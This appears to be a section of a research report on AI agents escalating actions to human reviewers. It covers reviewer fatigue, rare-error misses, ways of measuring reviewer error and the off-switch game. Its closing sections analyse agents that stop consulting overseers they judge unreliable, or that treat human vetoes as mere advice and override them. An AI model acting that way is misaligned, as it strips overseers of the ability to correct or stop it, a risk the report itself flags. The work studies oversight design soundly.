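In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the trade-off for a coding agent. Turan collected 125 actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and labelled each as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model scored the risk of each action, and the agent escalated those above a cutoff. The simulated reviewer was perfect up to a set number of reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%.

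| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a perfect reviewer, the best policy for the same agent was to escalate almost everything, because Turan counts letting a forbidden action through as 50 times worse than a false alarm. When the reviewer could tire, the safest escalation rate fell to between 64% and 72%.

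However, Turan acknowledges assuming the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. A curve that falls this steeply almost guarantees that the best escalation rate is below 100%. The percentages also don't carry over to other agents, because Turan considered 83 of the 125 actions dangerous. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer would give nearly all their attention to safe ones, and the best escalation rate would probably be much lower.

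Turan also had three language-model personas (one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on strict compliance) label the same actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Some of the simulated reviewer's misses may therefore be actions a reasonable person would have approved. But the personas were instructed to have different attitudes to risk, so 0.52 is a poor guide to how often real reviewers would disagree.

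### When mistakes become rare

The number of cases is only part of the problem, because people are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated it with a laboratory version of baggage screening. As the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The message matters* cites research that found the same effect in expert mammographers at work, so experience doesn't remove it.

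A better agent makes fewer mistakes, and reviewers miss a larger share of mistakes when they are rare. We can estimate the effect by interpolating between the two laboratory results, assuming the miss rate rises by the same amount each time mistakes become ten times rarer. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and a specialist reviews everything, the specialist's miss rate rises from about 16% to 30%. The share of tickets with a missed mistake still falls, from 1.6% to 0.3%, because the agent makes fewer mistakes. But the value of the review falls faster than the agent's error rate. On takeover tickets, a review prevents an average loss of about £167 with the weaker agent and £14 with the better one.

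Selective escalation has the opposite effect, because it concentrates the mistakes in the reviewer's queue. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 takeover tickets and gets 10 wrong. If the specialist reviews them all and misses 30% of the mistakes, three get through. The reviews cost £4,000 and the missed mistakes cost £6,000. Now suppose the agent escalates only the riskiest 100 tickets, which contain eight of the mistakes. Mistakes now make up 8% of the queue, so the specialist's miss rate falls to about 18%. The specialist misses 1.4 mistakes and never sees another two, so 3.4 get through. The total cost falls from £10,000 to about £7,250. If the miss rate had stayed at 30%, 4.4 mistakes would have got through and the total cost would have been £9,200.

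Screening can concentrate errors this much. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) used synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Among the applications their screening model flagged for review, about 11% were fraudulent with a strict cutoff and about 6% with a looser one.

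However, detection seems to depend on how often the reviewer meets each particular kind of mistake. In a screening-game experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the research paper on the experiment, reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. A specialist whose queue is 8% botched refunds may therefore still miss the one disguised takeover.

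These results all come from visual search, so it is also unclear how well they carry over to reading tickets. One likely cause of the misses, wandering attention, would carry over easily. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to it. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces false alarms as well as detections, which suggests that people demand stronger evidence and give up searching sooner. That would be an improvement if false alarms did more harm than misses, but on takeover tickets the misses do far more harm.

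### Deferral systems that allow for load

The simplest safeguard is a cap on each reviewer's cases. DeCCaF, a system built by Alves and colleagues, estimates each analyst's chance of error on each case, then assigns a whole batch at once, such as a day's work. It searches for the assignment with the lowest expected cost within everyone's quota. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, errors cost 8.4% less on average with DeCCaF than with the other methods tested.

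In the worked example, a cap of 41% would produce the best result. But DeCCaF's analysts are as accurate on their last case as on their first, so the method can't show where to set the cap. In the tests, each analyst also had to fill their quota, so the system could not leave an analyst partly idle to keep them accurate.

Zhang and colleagues model fatigue in their system, FALCON, which decides who should handle each case based on the case itself and how many the person has already done. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up, then gets worse along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns by trial and error over complete sessions, within limits on the share of cases it may pass on, so it can learn that giving the person a case now makes them less accurate later.

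The researchers compared FALCON with earlier methods on a task with 100 image categories, averaging accuracy over every possible division of work. After training on each fatigue pattern, FALCON was 0.8 percentage points better than the best alternative when the person barely tired, and 5.0 points better when the person tired quickly. It also did best when the simulated person followed the mammography curve. However, the model assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people don't recover during a session, so researchers can't use it to evaluate the effect of a break.

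Mou and colleagues' system estimates a person's current accuracy from the time step and whether their recent answers were right, without assuming a particular curve. They tested it with the accuracy patterns of three people who had labelled images online. It raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a method that ignored time. The gains were similar when they replayed the three people's actual answers, though with 200 answers each, the smallest gain could have been chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern over a session, and withholding all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A team could therefore get much of the benefit from a table of reviewer accuracy by time of day.

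These two systems make different assumptions about why the reviewer's accuracy declines. Mou and colleagues assume that accuracy depends on the time step, regardless of how many cases the reviewer has handled. Under that assumption, it is right to compare the agent's chance of error with the reviewer's current chance of error. But if reviewing cases causes the fatigue, using that comparison would send the reviewer too many cases early in the day.

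If h in the worked example starts each day at 0.05 and rises steadily with each review, with the same average as before, an agent that sets its threshold from the current h alone would start at 0.93 and finish near 0.72. It would escalate 52% of cases at a cost of 0.141, compared with 0.132 for a constant threshold of 0.765. Early reviews are more accurate than late ones, but each makes more of the later reviews worse. When fatigue builds up steadily, these effects cancel out, so the threshold should stay the same all day.

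Mou and colleagues point out that if a system rarely escalates because a reviewer has been doing badly, it cannot detect that the reviewer has recovered, since it observes the reviewer only on escalated cases. They suggest escalating a few cases just to check.

### Repairing the review first

If heavy workloads cause the errors, a team could improve the review before giving the agent more freedom. Mitchell and colleagues argue for this approach. They want agents to interrupt people at a few well-chosen points, with interfaces that make the agent's actions easier to follow. They also want organisations to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise their own fatigue, and help them keep up their skills in the underlying work.

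Suppose that, in the worked example, a second reviewer takes half of the cases, so that h rises half as fast with the share escalated. Even if the team leaves the threshold at 0.93, the cost falls from 0.200 to 0.132, which matches the lowest cost possible with one overloaded reviewer. If the team also chooses the best threshold, the cost falls to 0.109 and the best share to escalate rises from 41% to 55%, so improving the review process means that more cases should go to a human. Even if the second reviewer tripled the price of each review, the lowest cost would be 0.130, slightly better than with one reviewer at the original price.

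Extra staff or shorter shifts deal with workload, but the low-prevalence effect is much harder to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and other colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. The only change that increased detection of rare targets was mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

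*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested scattering known targets through the task and telling people afterwards whether they had found them. This helped, but the benefit depended on how often the particular target appeared in the probes. Planting botched refunds may therefore do little to help reviewers detect takeovers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases was no better for detecting cancers than having two people read each image.

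Incentives may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people got better at finding rare targets when some targets earned larger rewards than others, although rarity affected their performance more than the rewards did. Similarly, a support desk could give reviewers more credit for catching a takeover than for catching a botched refund.

Combining small approvals into larger ones also raises the share of approvals that contain a mistake. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, about 2% of batches of 20 contain a dangerous one. But the reviewer has to find one bad line among 20, so batching helps only if the screen makes that line stand out, for example by listing the files that the commands will delete.

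Repairs have limits, because agents can multiply faster than reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. Cutting the reviewer's workload too far can also make the reviewer worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite the "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. A specialist who sees three tickets a week may be rested but out of practice. The straight-line formula for h leaves out this effect, so it is least reliable at very low escalation rates.

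Repairing the review often involves giving the agent more freedom, because one way to help reviewers is to stop sending them cases that don't need a person. Suppose one specialist reviews both refunds and takeovers, including 20 takeover tickets a day on which the agent's p is 0.9, so about two of its proposals are wrong. If each extra refund review raises the specialist's miss rate on takeovers by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds 2 × 0.001 × £2,000, or £4, to the expected takeover losses. This brings the full cost of a refund review to £8 and lowers the refund threshold from 0.73 to 0.47. The agent should then handle nearly all refunds itself, so that the specialist has more attention for takeovers.

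## How can a reviewer's error rate be measured well enough to set a threshold?

The approval rate is the easiest figure to get, because every review tool logs it, but it is almost useless for measuring error. If 2% of an agent's proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of proposals, a reviewer who catches half of the bad ones approves 99%, and one who clicks "approve" without reading approves 100%. False alarms can hide even this two-percentage-point difference, since a reviewer who blocks one proposal in 50 at random also approves 98%.

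An override shows that the reviewer disagreed with the agent, but not which of them was right. On 1,000 takeover tickets with p at 0.97, the specialist who misses 30% of wrong proposals and blocks 5% of right ones would override about 70 proposals, of which 21 were wrong and 49 were right. A team that counted every override as an agent mistake would put the agent's error rate at 7% instead of 3%, and its log would not identify the nine wrong proposals that the specialist approved.

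Lonkar wants the record to separate errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, correct answers the reviewer needlessly changed, and cases too ambiguous to settle. Sorting decisions this way requires a source of correct answers other than the reviewer being tested.

### Planting known errors

In a seeded test, the team knows the answers because it planted the errors. Anthropic did this once per person in the Claude Code study. Many airports do it all day with software called threat image projection, which inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. The hit rate is the share of planted items that the screener reports, so it equals 1 − m.

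*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, using 1.2 million images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of luck. Reaching 0.7, the usual minimum for rough comparisons, took 125 images per screener on average. It took 214 to reach 0.8, which psychologists recommend when a low score has consequences for the person, and 481 to reach 0.9.

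Setting a threshold is easier than ranking individual reviewers. Reliability at the airport fell over four years, even though each score became more precise, because the screeners became more alike. This made them harder to rank, but it didn't make their average miss rate harder to estimate. If tickets go to whichever specialist is free, the threshold depends on that average, so the team can pool everyone's results.

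The bigger worry is that people may not treat planted errors like real ones. The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. The planted images were therefore useful for ranking screeners but overstated the group's hit rate on real items.

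*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found one likely reason. In the study, 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images and judged that 34% contained a visible artifact or an implausible scene. In one, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. EU rules require screeners with low hit rates to retrain, which gives them a reason to learn what the fakes look like. Repetition may also help them. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study drew on libraries of about 1,000 images and replaced at least a tenth of them each year. Hit rates rose over the period, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

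To avoid crude fakes, a support desk can test reviewers with real tickets that the agent got wrong, changing the names and dates and intercepting any approval before it takes effect. The desk can't include mistakes that nobody caught, so this test will probably understate the miss rate too. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of test items that represents what people actually need to find, allowing for how hard each one is to spot.

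Planting errors also makes errors more common. The airport's software put planted threats in 2.9% of bags, far above the rate of real bombs and guns, and people find a larger share of threats when threats are more common. The measured miss rate therefore holds only while the planting continues. Instant feedback is also risky, because a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no planted threat may wrongly conclude that it contains no real one. A fraud specialist could make the same mistake after blocking a ticket and learning that it wasn't a test.

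Finally, a hit rate has to be read alongside a false-alarm rate. The airport's system could not measure false alarms, because its count of rejected ordinary bags included many that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. *Reliable Measurements of Threat Detection* (2003) combines the two rates into one score, d′, by converting each to a position on the normal curve and subtracting. Someone who catches 90% of threats scores 2.9 if they stop 5% of clean bags, and 1.3 if they stop half of them. Setting a threshold requires m and f separately, so the desk should plant tickets with proposals known to be right as well as tickets with proposals known to be wrong.

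### Asking a second reviewer

A second reviewer can decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the earlier decision or the agent's proposal. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior colleague with the full file decides the case. This method suits a desk whose reviewers decide each case from scratch, because it estimates h directly on real cases. It requires one extra review for every sampled case and another for each disagreement.

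Lonkar lists four causes of disagreement: a slip by one of the two, ambiguous evidence, ambiguous instructions, and a source document that contradicts itself. Only slips should count toward h, so the senior colleague should be free to answer "nobody can tell" instead of inventing a verdict.

The method fails when both reviewers make the same mistake. If two specialists are each wrong on 5% of two-way decisions, independently, they will disagree on 9.5% of cases. If the senior colleague is always right, the team will measure each specialist's error rate as 4.75%, which is close enough. But if the specialists are both wrong on the same 3% of cases, they will disagree on only 4%, and the measured rate will be 2%. That would put the takeover threshold at 0.978 instead of 0.948. To catch this, the team also has to send the senior colleague some of the cases the specialists agreed on, without saying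 which ones those are.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events sometimes show whether a reviewer was right. If the specialist lets a takeover ticket through as routine and a thief has the account, the customer will eventually complain. Auditing decisions against later outcomes costs little, but it is slow and works only for actions that went ahead. If the specialist freezes the account, no theft follows, whether or not there was a thief. A lender has the same problem because an applicant it rejects never gets the chance to repay or default.

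This gap distorts the miss rate. Of the 1,000 takeover tickets above, the specialist approves about 930, and nine of those turn out badly. To calculate m, the team also needs to know how many wrong proposals the specialist blocked. The true number is 21, but those tickets are not labelled among the 70 blocks. If the team assumes that every block was right, it calculates a miss rate of 9 in 79, or 11%, instead of the true 9 in 30, or 30%.

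For cheap actions such as refunds, the desk can let a small random share of blocked proposals go ahead and check the outcomes. It can't do that with possible thefts, so it has to investigate a sample of the freezes, for instance by calling the customers.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a similar process for food benefits in the United States. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, helps low-income households buy food. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. This produces far better answers than rereading the same file. But the sample contains only households that receive benefits, so auditors can't use it to estimate how many eligible people a state wrongly turned away.

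### Estimating error rates without any answers

Patterns of agreement between reviewers contain information about their errors, even when nobody can supply the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate when the true answer to a question is unavailable, as can happen with patient records.

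Imagine that three reviewers, A, B and C, separately decide the same 1,000 two-way cases.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Cases | Cases where the majority is wrong (final estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 685 | 1 |
| A | 55 | 19 |
| B | 85 | 9 |
| C | 175 | 4 |

If the majority vote is always treated as correct, A made 55 errors, B made 85 and C made 175. But C disagrees with the others so often that C's vote should count for less, and when B and C both disagree with A, A has a fair chance of being right.

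The documentation for Toloka's software version, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, describes two alternating steps. The first uses the current error rates to calculate how probable each answer is on each case, and the second uses those probabilities to recount each reviewer's errors. In the example, the majority vote's estimates of 5.5%, 8.5% and 17.5% become 5.6%, 9.4% and 19.5% after the first recount and eventually settle at 5%, 10% and 20%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The example gives each reviewer a single error rate, but the full method estimates a separate one for each true answer, so it can produce both m and f.

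The method's weak point is its assumption that, among cases with the same true answer, one reviewer's errors are unrelated to another's. If we add 50 tickets with a misleading message that fools all three reviewers, they agree on every one, so the method counts them as right. It still estimates A's error rate at about 5%, although A is now wrong on 9.5% of cases. Using the agent as one of the three raters would save paying a reviewer, but it is a poor choice because agents and reviewers tend to err on the same cases.

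The method also needs at least three people on each case, because two reviewers produce only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to work out two error rates. A desk with two fraud specialists is better off with seeded tests and a senior colleague.

### Sampling the cases that the agent escalates

Any method of measuring h has to sample the cases that reach the reviewer. A specialist who decides afresh might be wrong on 2% of ordinary tickets but 20% of the hardest tenth. A random sample of all tickets would give an h of 3.8%, which puts the takeover threshold at 0.96. If the agent escalates only the hardest tenth, the true h is 20% and the threshold should be 0.798. With the threshold set at 0.96, an agent with a p of 0.9 would escalate at an expected cost of £404, when acting alone would cost £200.

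The sample should also cover normal working conditions, because results from a quiet room on a Monday morning are a poor guide to how reviewers handle their sixtieth ticket on a Friday. Moving the threshold changes which cases reach reviewers, so the team should store the agent's p with every test result. It can then calculate h separately for cases near the threshold, which are the ones a small change in the threshold would affect.

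### How precise is the estimate?

Suppose a team has done all this properly and finds that its specialist misjudged 10 of 200 escalated tickets. That gives an h of 5%, but a better or worse specialist could have produced the same count by chance. A standard 95% interval for h runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. On Rezvanjoo's takeover ticket, where the threshold is 0.998 before accounting for reviewer error, the correct threshold could therefore be between 0.908 and 0.971.

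An agent with a p of 0.95 falls inside that range. Acting alone costs £100, while asking costs £58 if h is 2.7% and £184 if it is 9.0%. Because the cost of asking rises in a straight line with h, the team can compare average costs using only its best estimate of h. At 5%, asking costs £104, so the agent should act. But if h is actually 2.7%, the low end of the interval, acting alone costs £42 more per ticket than asking. Over 1,000 such tickets the loss would be £42,000, while reviewing a few hundred more cases twice to narrow the interval would cost a few thousand pounds.

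| Errors found | 95% interval for h | Range of takeover thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 200 | 2.7% to 9.0% | 0.908 to 0.971 |
| 40 in 800 | 3.7% to 6.7% | 0.931 to 0.961 |
| 100 in 2,000 | 4.1% to 6.0% | 0.938 to 0.957 |

Quadrupling the number of cases roughly halves the width of the interval. Even 2,000 cases don't settle whether an agent at 0.95 should act or ask, but with that many cases, acting when it should have asked would lose at most about £14 a ticket.

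A clean record is weak evidence of a low error rate unless it covers many cases. If a specialist makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on h is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. No errors in 200 cases therefore still allows an h of about 1.5%, which would add £30 to the £4 cost of a review on the takeover ticket. To show that the specialist's mistakes cost no more than the review, the team would need about 1,500 cases without an error. Lonkar calculates that an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 such cases.

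These figures assume that the cases are independent. Lonkar warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials can badly understate the uncertainty, and support tickets often come in batches too. If the 200 tickets were 40 batches of five near-identical messages, and the specialist treated every ticket in a batch alike, the evidence would amount to two errors in 40, and the interval would run from 1.4% to 16.5%.

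The approve-or-block desk can set its threshold for expensive tickets from a much less precise estimate of m. If its specialist misses 30 of 100 planted mistakes, m lies between about 22% and 40%. If we ignore false alarms, the takeover threshold is 0.997 at both ends of that range. The refund threshold varies from 0.56 to 0.66 over the same range, but an error on a refund costs only £15. So a team should establish which kind of review it has before paying for a large sample. Where a wrong block only delays a case, 100 planted errors may be enough to set the threshold, although the team would need more to predict its losses.

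### Testing whether the answer would change

Chohlas-Wood's simulation shows what to do when nobody has measured the reviewers' error rate. From October 2027, states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefit costs. The simulation compares ways of checking cases before payment. In one, a language model flags possible errors for a person to check. In another, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest. In a combined approach, staff check the flags in order of risk, then search the cases without flags.

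The main version of the simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real flagged errors they check. No one had measured such a system, so Chohlas-Wood reran the simulation at 60% and 100%. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6% would fall below 6%.

| Reviewer corrects a flagged error | AI flags only | Combined approach |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 17 | 24 |
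| 80% of the time | 19 | 26 |
| 100% of the time | 21 | 27 |

Even with the weakest reviewers, the combined approach works almost everywhere, so a state choosing between it and searching by risk alone would not need a precise error rate for its staff. The size of the savings does depend on that rate. Searching by risk alone costs about seven times as much as the combined approach if an ordinary search corrects errors half the time, but 2.8 times as much if it does so 80% of the time.

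A test like this also shows what to measure first. The AI-only result ranged from 14 to 27 jurisdictions depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect, a far wider range than changes in reviewer performance produced. A state with money for one study should measure the AI first. But the simulation varies one assumption at a time and treats each correction as independent, so it doesn't show what would happen if a weak AI and weak reviewers failed on the same cases.

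The support desk can run the same check on its 200 tickets. For any h between 2.7% and 9.0%, an agent should escalate the takeover ticket if its p is 0.90 and act if its p is 0.98. The right choice depends on where h falls in that range only when p is between 0.908 and 0.971. The team already knows h well enough if few tickets have a p in that band, but it should keep measuring if most do.

### Why some random review has to continue

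Once a team lowers the threshold, the agent acts alone on more cases and nobody checks them. Complaints will reveal only the mistakes that people notice and report. Software can detect that the tickets have started to look different, but as Lonkar points out, such alerts cannot establish accuracy without a fresh set of checked cases. The desk therefore has to keep sending a random sample of all cases to a person, including those on which the agent is confident. It needs that sample to check whether p is still calibrated and to find out how reviewers would do on the cases they no longer see, in case the threshold has to go back up.

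These reviews can reveal a drop in the agent's accuracy, although they waste money by the rule for a single ticket. If p is 0.999 on a takeover ticket, acting alone costs £2 and even a perfect review costs £4, so reviewing 50 of every 1,000 such tickets each month would cost an extra £100. If the agent's true chance of being right had slipped to 0.98, acting alone on 1,000 tickets would cost £40,000 a month instead of £2,000. Accurate reviews of the sample would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake within three months. One mistake wouldn't prove that anything had changed, but it would justify a larger sample.

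The sampling rate can vary by type of case. A desk could review one in 20 takeovers and one in 500 refunds, as long as it records those rates and weights the results accordingly. State auditors' SNAP records include sampling weights for this purpose, and Chohlas-Wood's simulation would not have been possible without the auditors' monthly reviews.

Random review also gives reviewers practice at the underlying work, practice that Mitchell and colleagues warn automation takes away. A specialist who sees only the strangest tickets can forget what an ordinary one looks like. Some of the sampled tickets should therefore arrive without the agent's proposal, so that the specialist has to work out the answer. Because a random sample of a good agent's work contains few errors, the desk should plant some in it.

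## Should the agent itself judge how reliable its overseer is?

So far, the organisation has measured the reviewer and set the threshold. An agent could do both itself. It sees every verdict, so it might learn that one specialist is less careful after lunch and another never opens the login history. The danger is that an agent that judges its overseers unreliable will stop consulting them or ignore their objections.

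### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a robot (the agent) and a human (the reviewer). The agent has an action in mind and can carry it out without giving the reviewer a chance to stop it, propose it and wait for the reviewer to allow or forbid it, or switch itself off. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the reviewer, but it is unsure what that is.

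Let U be the value of the action to the reviewer, positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. Stopping is worth zero. The reviewer knows U but the agent doesn't, so the agent has to work with E, the average over all the values it considers possible. Let π(U) be the probability that the reviewer allows an action of value U. The agent's incentive to ask is then

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

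The first term is the expected value of asking, since the agent gets U if the reviewer allows the action and zero otherwise. The second is the value of the best option without asking, which is to act if the action has a positive expected value and to stop if it doesn't. The agent should ask when Δ is above zero, or above c if the review reduces the payoff by c.

In this model, a rational reviewer allows every helpful action and forbids every harmful one. The agent therefore never does worse by asking than by acting alone or switching itself off.

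*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will agree, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking is still better, but it would be worse if the review itself reduced the value by more than half a unit.

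An agent that is certain of U learns nothing by asking. If it is certain that the action helps, a fallible reviewer can only block the action wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is optimal for such an agent only if the reviewer is rational. Even then the agent gains nothing, so it would act alone if review took any time or effort. Their example of a fallible reviewer is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

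### How much error rules out asking?

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the agent asks a reviewer who errs with probability ε, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε. Asking is therefore worth

0.9(1 − ε) − 0.1ε = 0.9 − ε.

For this to beat acting, ε must be below 0.1, the agent's own chance of error. The same rule applies to a reviewer who decides from scratch, except that here ε replaces h and the review itself causes no loss. F equals L because forbidding a good action and allowing a bad one both lose 1 here.

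If a bad action does more harm, the agent should accept a worse reviewer, up to a point.

| Value of a bad action | Value of acting | Value of asking | Ask if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 − ε | 0.10 |
| −5 | 0.4 | 0.9 − 1.4ε | 0.36 |
| −9 | 0 | 0.9 − 1.8ε | 0.50 |
| −20 | −1.1 | 0.9 − 2.9ε | 0.31 |

At −9, acting and stopping are equally good, so any reviewer better than a coin flip is worth asking. At −20, the agent would stop on its own judgment, so a reviewer is worth asking only if they rarely let a bad action through.

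Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that reviewers err less when more is at stake. Their formula is

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how erratic the reviewer is. A reviewer with β near zero is almost always right, and one with a very large β is close to flipping a coin. In the +1 or −1 case, ε is below 0.1 only if β is below about 0.46.

They also solve the game for an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

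Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the reviewer's decision responds to the value of the action, and C is the event that the reviewer overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of an overruling that depends on U. The second is the agent's expected loss if the overruling happened at random, as when lightning hits the switch. An agent that is very sure of itself (low σ) and faces a very erratic reviewer (high β) has no reason to ask, as in the toddler example.

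Under the formula for π, the chance that a reviewer allows a harmful action is always below one half and falls towards zero as the harm grows. But the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, a rate that no value of β can produce. An agent that used this formula would rely far too heavily on such reviewers.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the formula and the normal distribution. They showed that the agent needs only five numbers, namely the chance that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the reviewer's chance of deciding correctly in each case. In this report's notation these correspond to p, F, L, 1 − f and 1 − m, so their game is the approve-or-block model with a free review. The value of asking is

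p(1 − f)F − (1 − p)mL.

Their theorem as printed has 1 − m in place of m, but the proof has the correct term.

With the testers' miss rate of 86.4% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, asking is worth 0.79 when a good action is worth +1 and a bad one −1, slightly less than acting. If a bad action is worth −5 instead, asking is worth 0.44 and acting 0.40. Even a reviewer with this miss rate is then worth asking, provided the review itself reduces the value by less than 0.04.

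### Binding verdicts and advice

In the off-switch game, an agent that asks its overseer must accept the answer. An agent could instead treat the answer as evidence, revise its estimate by Bayes' rule, and decide for itself.

In the +1 or −1 case, with a reviewer who errs 20% of the time, asking is worth 0.7 if the verdict is binding, and acting without asking is worth 0.8. If the verdict is only advice, a "no" lowers the chance that the action is good from 0.90 to 0.69. The action is still more likely to help than harm, so the agent goes ahead, and the expected value stays at 0.8 minus whatever is lost by holding the review. If the reviewer errs only 5% of the time, a "no" lowers the chance to 0.32 and the agent stops. The expected value is then 0.85, the same as with a binding verdict.

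I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that free information, including advice, never makes a decision worse on average for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real agents will meet these conditions. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and an agent that might update wrongly should sometimes refuse free information. Some agents designed to pay special attention to the worst outcome should also sometimes refuse it, because it might mislead them.

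Binding verdicts are much more sensitive to error. Neth imagines a noisy channel that occasionally turns Alice's "yes" into "no" or the reverse. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, as in the second hotel example, flipping just over 1.2% of her answers makes asking worse than booking.

A reviewer who can only advise, however, has no veto. In a simple yes-or-no case, the agent obeys a "no" only if it thinks the reviewer is reliable enough that it would have accepted a binding verdict anyway. An organisation whose reviewers can only advise therefore shouldn't count them as a safeguard against an overconfident agent.

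If the agent is right 90% of the time, as it believes, giving a binding veto to a reviewer who errs 20% of the time lowers the expected value of each decision by 0.1 compared with letting the agent act alone. If the agent is actually right only 60% of the time, the veto raises the expected value from 0.2 to 0.4. The veto is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the agent is this overconfident.

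Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied an agent that treats a human's orders as advice. In each of many rounds, the human orders an action, and the agent uses all the orders so far to infer what the human wants, then does whatever would best achieve it. If the agent's model of the human is right, this policy never does worse on average than obeying every order, and it does better whenever the human sometimes gives bad orders.

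In the simulations, agents eventually outperformed blind obedience by the most when the human was most erratic, because there were more bad orders to correct. They also took longer to learn from such a human. As they learned, they obeyed less, until they followed only orders that matched what they would have chosen themselves.

### When the agent misjudges itself and the reviewer

The case for letting an agent weigh its overseer's judgement depends on the agent's own estimates. If the reviewer decides afresh, the agent acts alone when p + h > 1 − c/L. It therefore acts alone more often if it overrates itself or underrates the reviewer.

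On the takeover ticket, c/L is 0.002. Suppose the agent believes that p is 0.95 and h is 0.10. Because p + h is 1.05, it acts, with an expected loss of £100 instead of the £204 it would expect from asking. If p is actually 0.70 and h is 0.05, the expected loss from acting is £600, compared with £104 from asking.

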